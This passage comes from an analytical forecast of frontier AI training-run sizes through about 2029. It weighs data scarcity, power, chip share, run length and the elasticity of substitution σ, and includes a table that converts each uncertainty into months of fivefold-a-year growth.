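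At the second stage, 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP is less than the midpoint data estimate would support, so data does not limit the run. If the stock of data is instead at the bottom of its range, it supports only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a sparse model. The run would then perform as well as a balanced run of 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the refitted Chinchilla formula, or 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the coupled formula. These numbers are rough because both formulas come from fits to dense models and far milder data shortages.

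A developer this short of data would probably generate more. If synthetic data doubles the compute required, as Epoch AI guesses, the run's effective scale would be about 1.1 × 10²⁹, more than either formula gives. *AI in 2030* offers some supporting evidence from reinforcement learning. It reports that DeepSeek started with tens of millions of human-written tokens when it trained its R1 reasoning model, and the model generated trillions more during training. That worked for problems with checkable answers, but it is much less clear that it would work for general knowledge.

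### How σ compares with the other uncertainties

The next table converts several of the uncertainties in the forecast into months of growth at the fivefold rate.

| What varies | Effect on run size | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing spare chips to save power | 1.02 to 1.2 times | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Coupled or refitted formula, with data at the bottom of its range | 2.4 times | 6 |
| Run length, from two to nine months | 4.5 times | 11 |
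| One run's share of installed capacity, from 2.5% to 26% | 10 times | 17 |
| Power for one run, from 2 to 45 GW | 22 times | 23 |

The 2.5% in the fourth row is the share that *AI in 2030* gives for a frontier run in 2025. Epoch AI assumes ten times that share in its ceilings, reasoning that a company can reserve most of its newest chips for one run. A company that kept most of those chips for customers and experiments would train a much smaller model. Substituting between chips and power could not make up the difference at any value of σ, because the run would have less of both in the same proportion.

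The share can't keep rising for long. It about doubles each year because training compute grows faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so it goes from 2.5% in 2025 to 26% by early 2029. The power ceiling of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP gives nearly the same date. Starting from Grok 4 and growing fivefold a year, the largest run reaches it in the spring of 2029. If runs stop getting longer and growth falls to 3.6-fold a year, it gets there about a year later.

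Past that point, σ affects the growth rate as well as the level. With σ below 1, the largest run eventually grows only as fast as its scarcest input. Suppose that from 2029 the power available for AI grows by 20% a year, energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, and the computing power of the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year. With a low σ, the largest run would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Under Cobb-Douglas, with power at 29% of cost, it would grow 2.2-fold a year and after three years would be 2.3 times as large as with a low σ.
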